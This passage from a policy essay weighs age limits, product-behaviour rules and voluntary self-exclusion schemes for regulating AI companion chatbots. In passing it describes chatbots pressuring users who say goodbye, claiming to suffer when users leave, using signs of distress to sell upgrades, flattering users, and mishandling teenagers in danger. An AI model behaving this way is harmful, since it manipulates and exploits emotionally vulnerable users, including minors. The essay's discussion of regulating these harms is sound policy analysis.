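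The same result means that distressed teenagers would lose access about as often as others, and some would lose something useful. Many young people who turn to AI for their mental health have nobody they can confide in. A 16-year-old who can't tell her parents why she is unhappy might get decent advice from an assistant at midnight. If lawmakers take that away, they should at least make sure she can reach someone else.

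### Age limits, product rules or self-exclusion?

The case for some age limits is still good. Minors have less experience with relationships, companion apps have responded badly to simulated teenagers in danger, and most of what teenagers do with AI doesn't require a companion. A reasonable law would keep under-18s out of sexual role-play and products built to form a bond with them, while letting them use assistants with stronger safeguards. But an assistant can become a companion when a user asks it to, so the limit has to apply to the behavior as well as the app.

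Age limits don't protect adults, who make up most of the known cases of delusion. No major law tries to exclude people with a psychiatric history, which would be much harder to justify than excluding children. Companies would need to know their users' diagnoses, some people would avoid a doctor to keep their access, and anyone in a first psychotic episode would pass the check.

Rules about how the product behaves avoid these problems because they protect people without anyone having to identify them, including a 15-year-old who has lied about her age. Legislators could forbid chatbots to pressure users who say goodbye, claim to suffer when users leave, or use signs of distress to sell upgrades. Some companies already avoid pressuring departing users voluntarily. An inspector can also test a product rule by holding a few hundred conversations with the app, whereas checking an age limit means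 finding out who the users are. But without inspections, product rules will go unenforced, as happened in Belgium.

Product rules have drawbacks too. They restrict adults who want an intense fictional romance and are not harmed by it, and they are hard to write for harms such as flattery, which comes in degrees. Companies outside a country's jurisdiction can ignore them, and people can run freely downloadable models on their own computers. As gambling stake limits suggest, a rule can restrict one feature while total revenue continues to rise, so regulators would need to see results for the heaviest and most vulnerable users, not just confirmation that the feature has gone.

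Voluntary self-exclusion is a useful addition for adults who want to stop and can't. Someone who deletes one companion app can install another within minutes, so a scheme would have to cover many companies at once, as GamStop does. It should also let people block only companionship and role-play, because many of them need an assistant for work. It would probably reach few people, and hardly any of those who believe the chatbot has chosen them for a mission. But it restricts only people who ask for it, so it is much easier to defend than a ban on adults.
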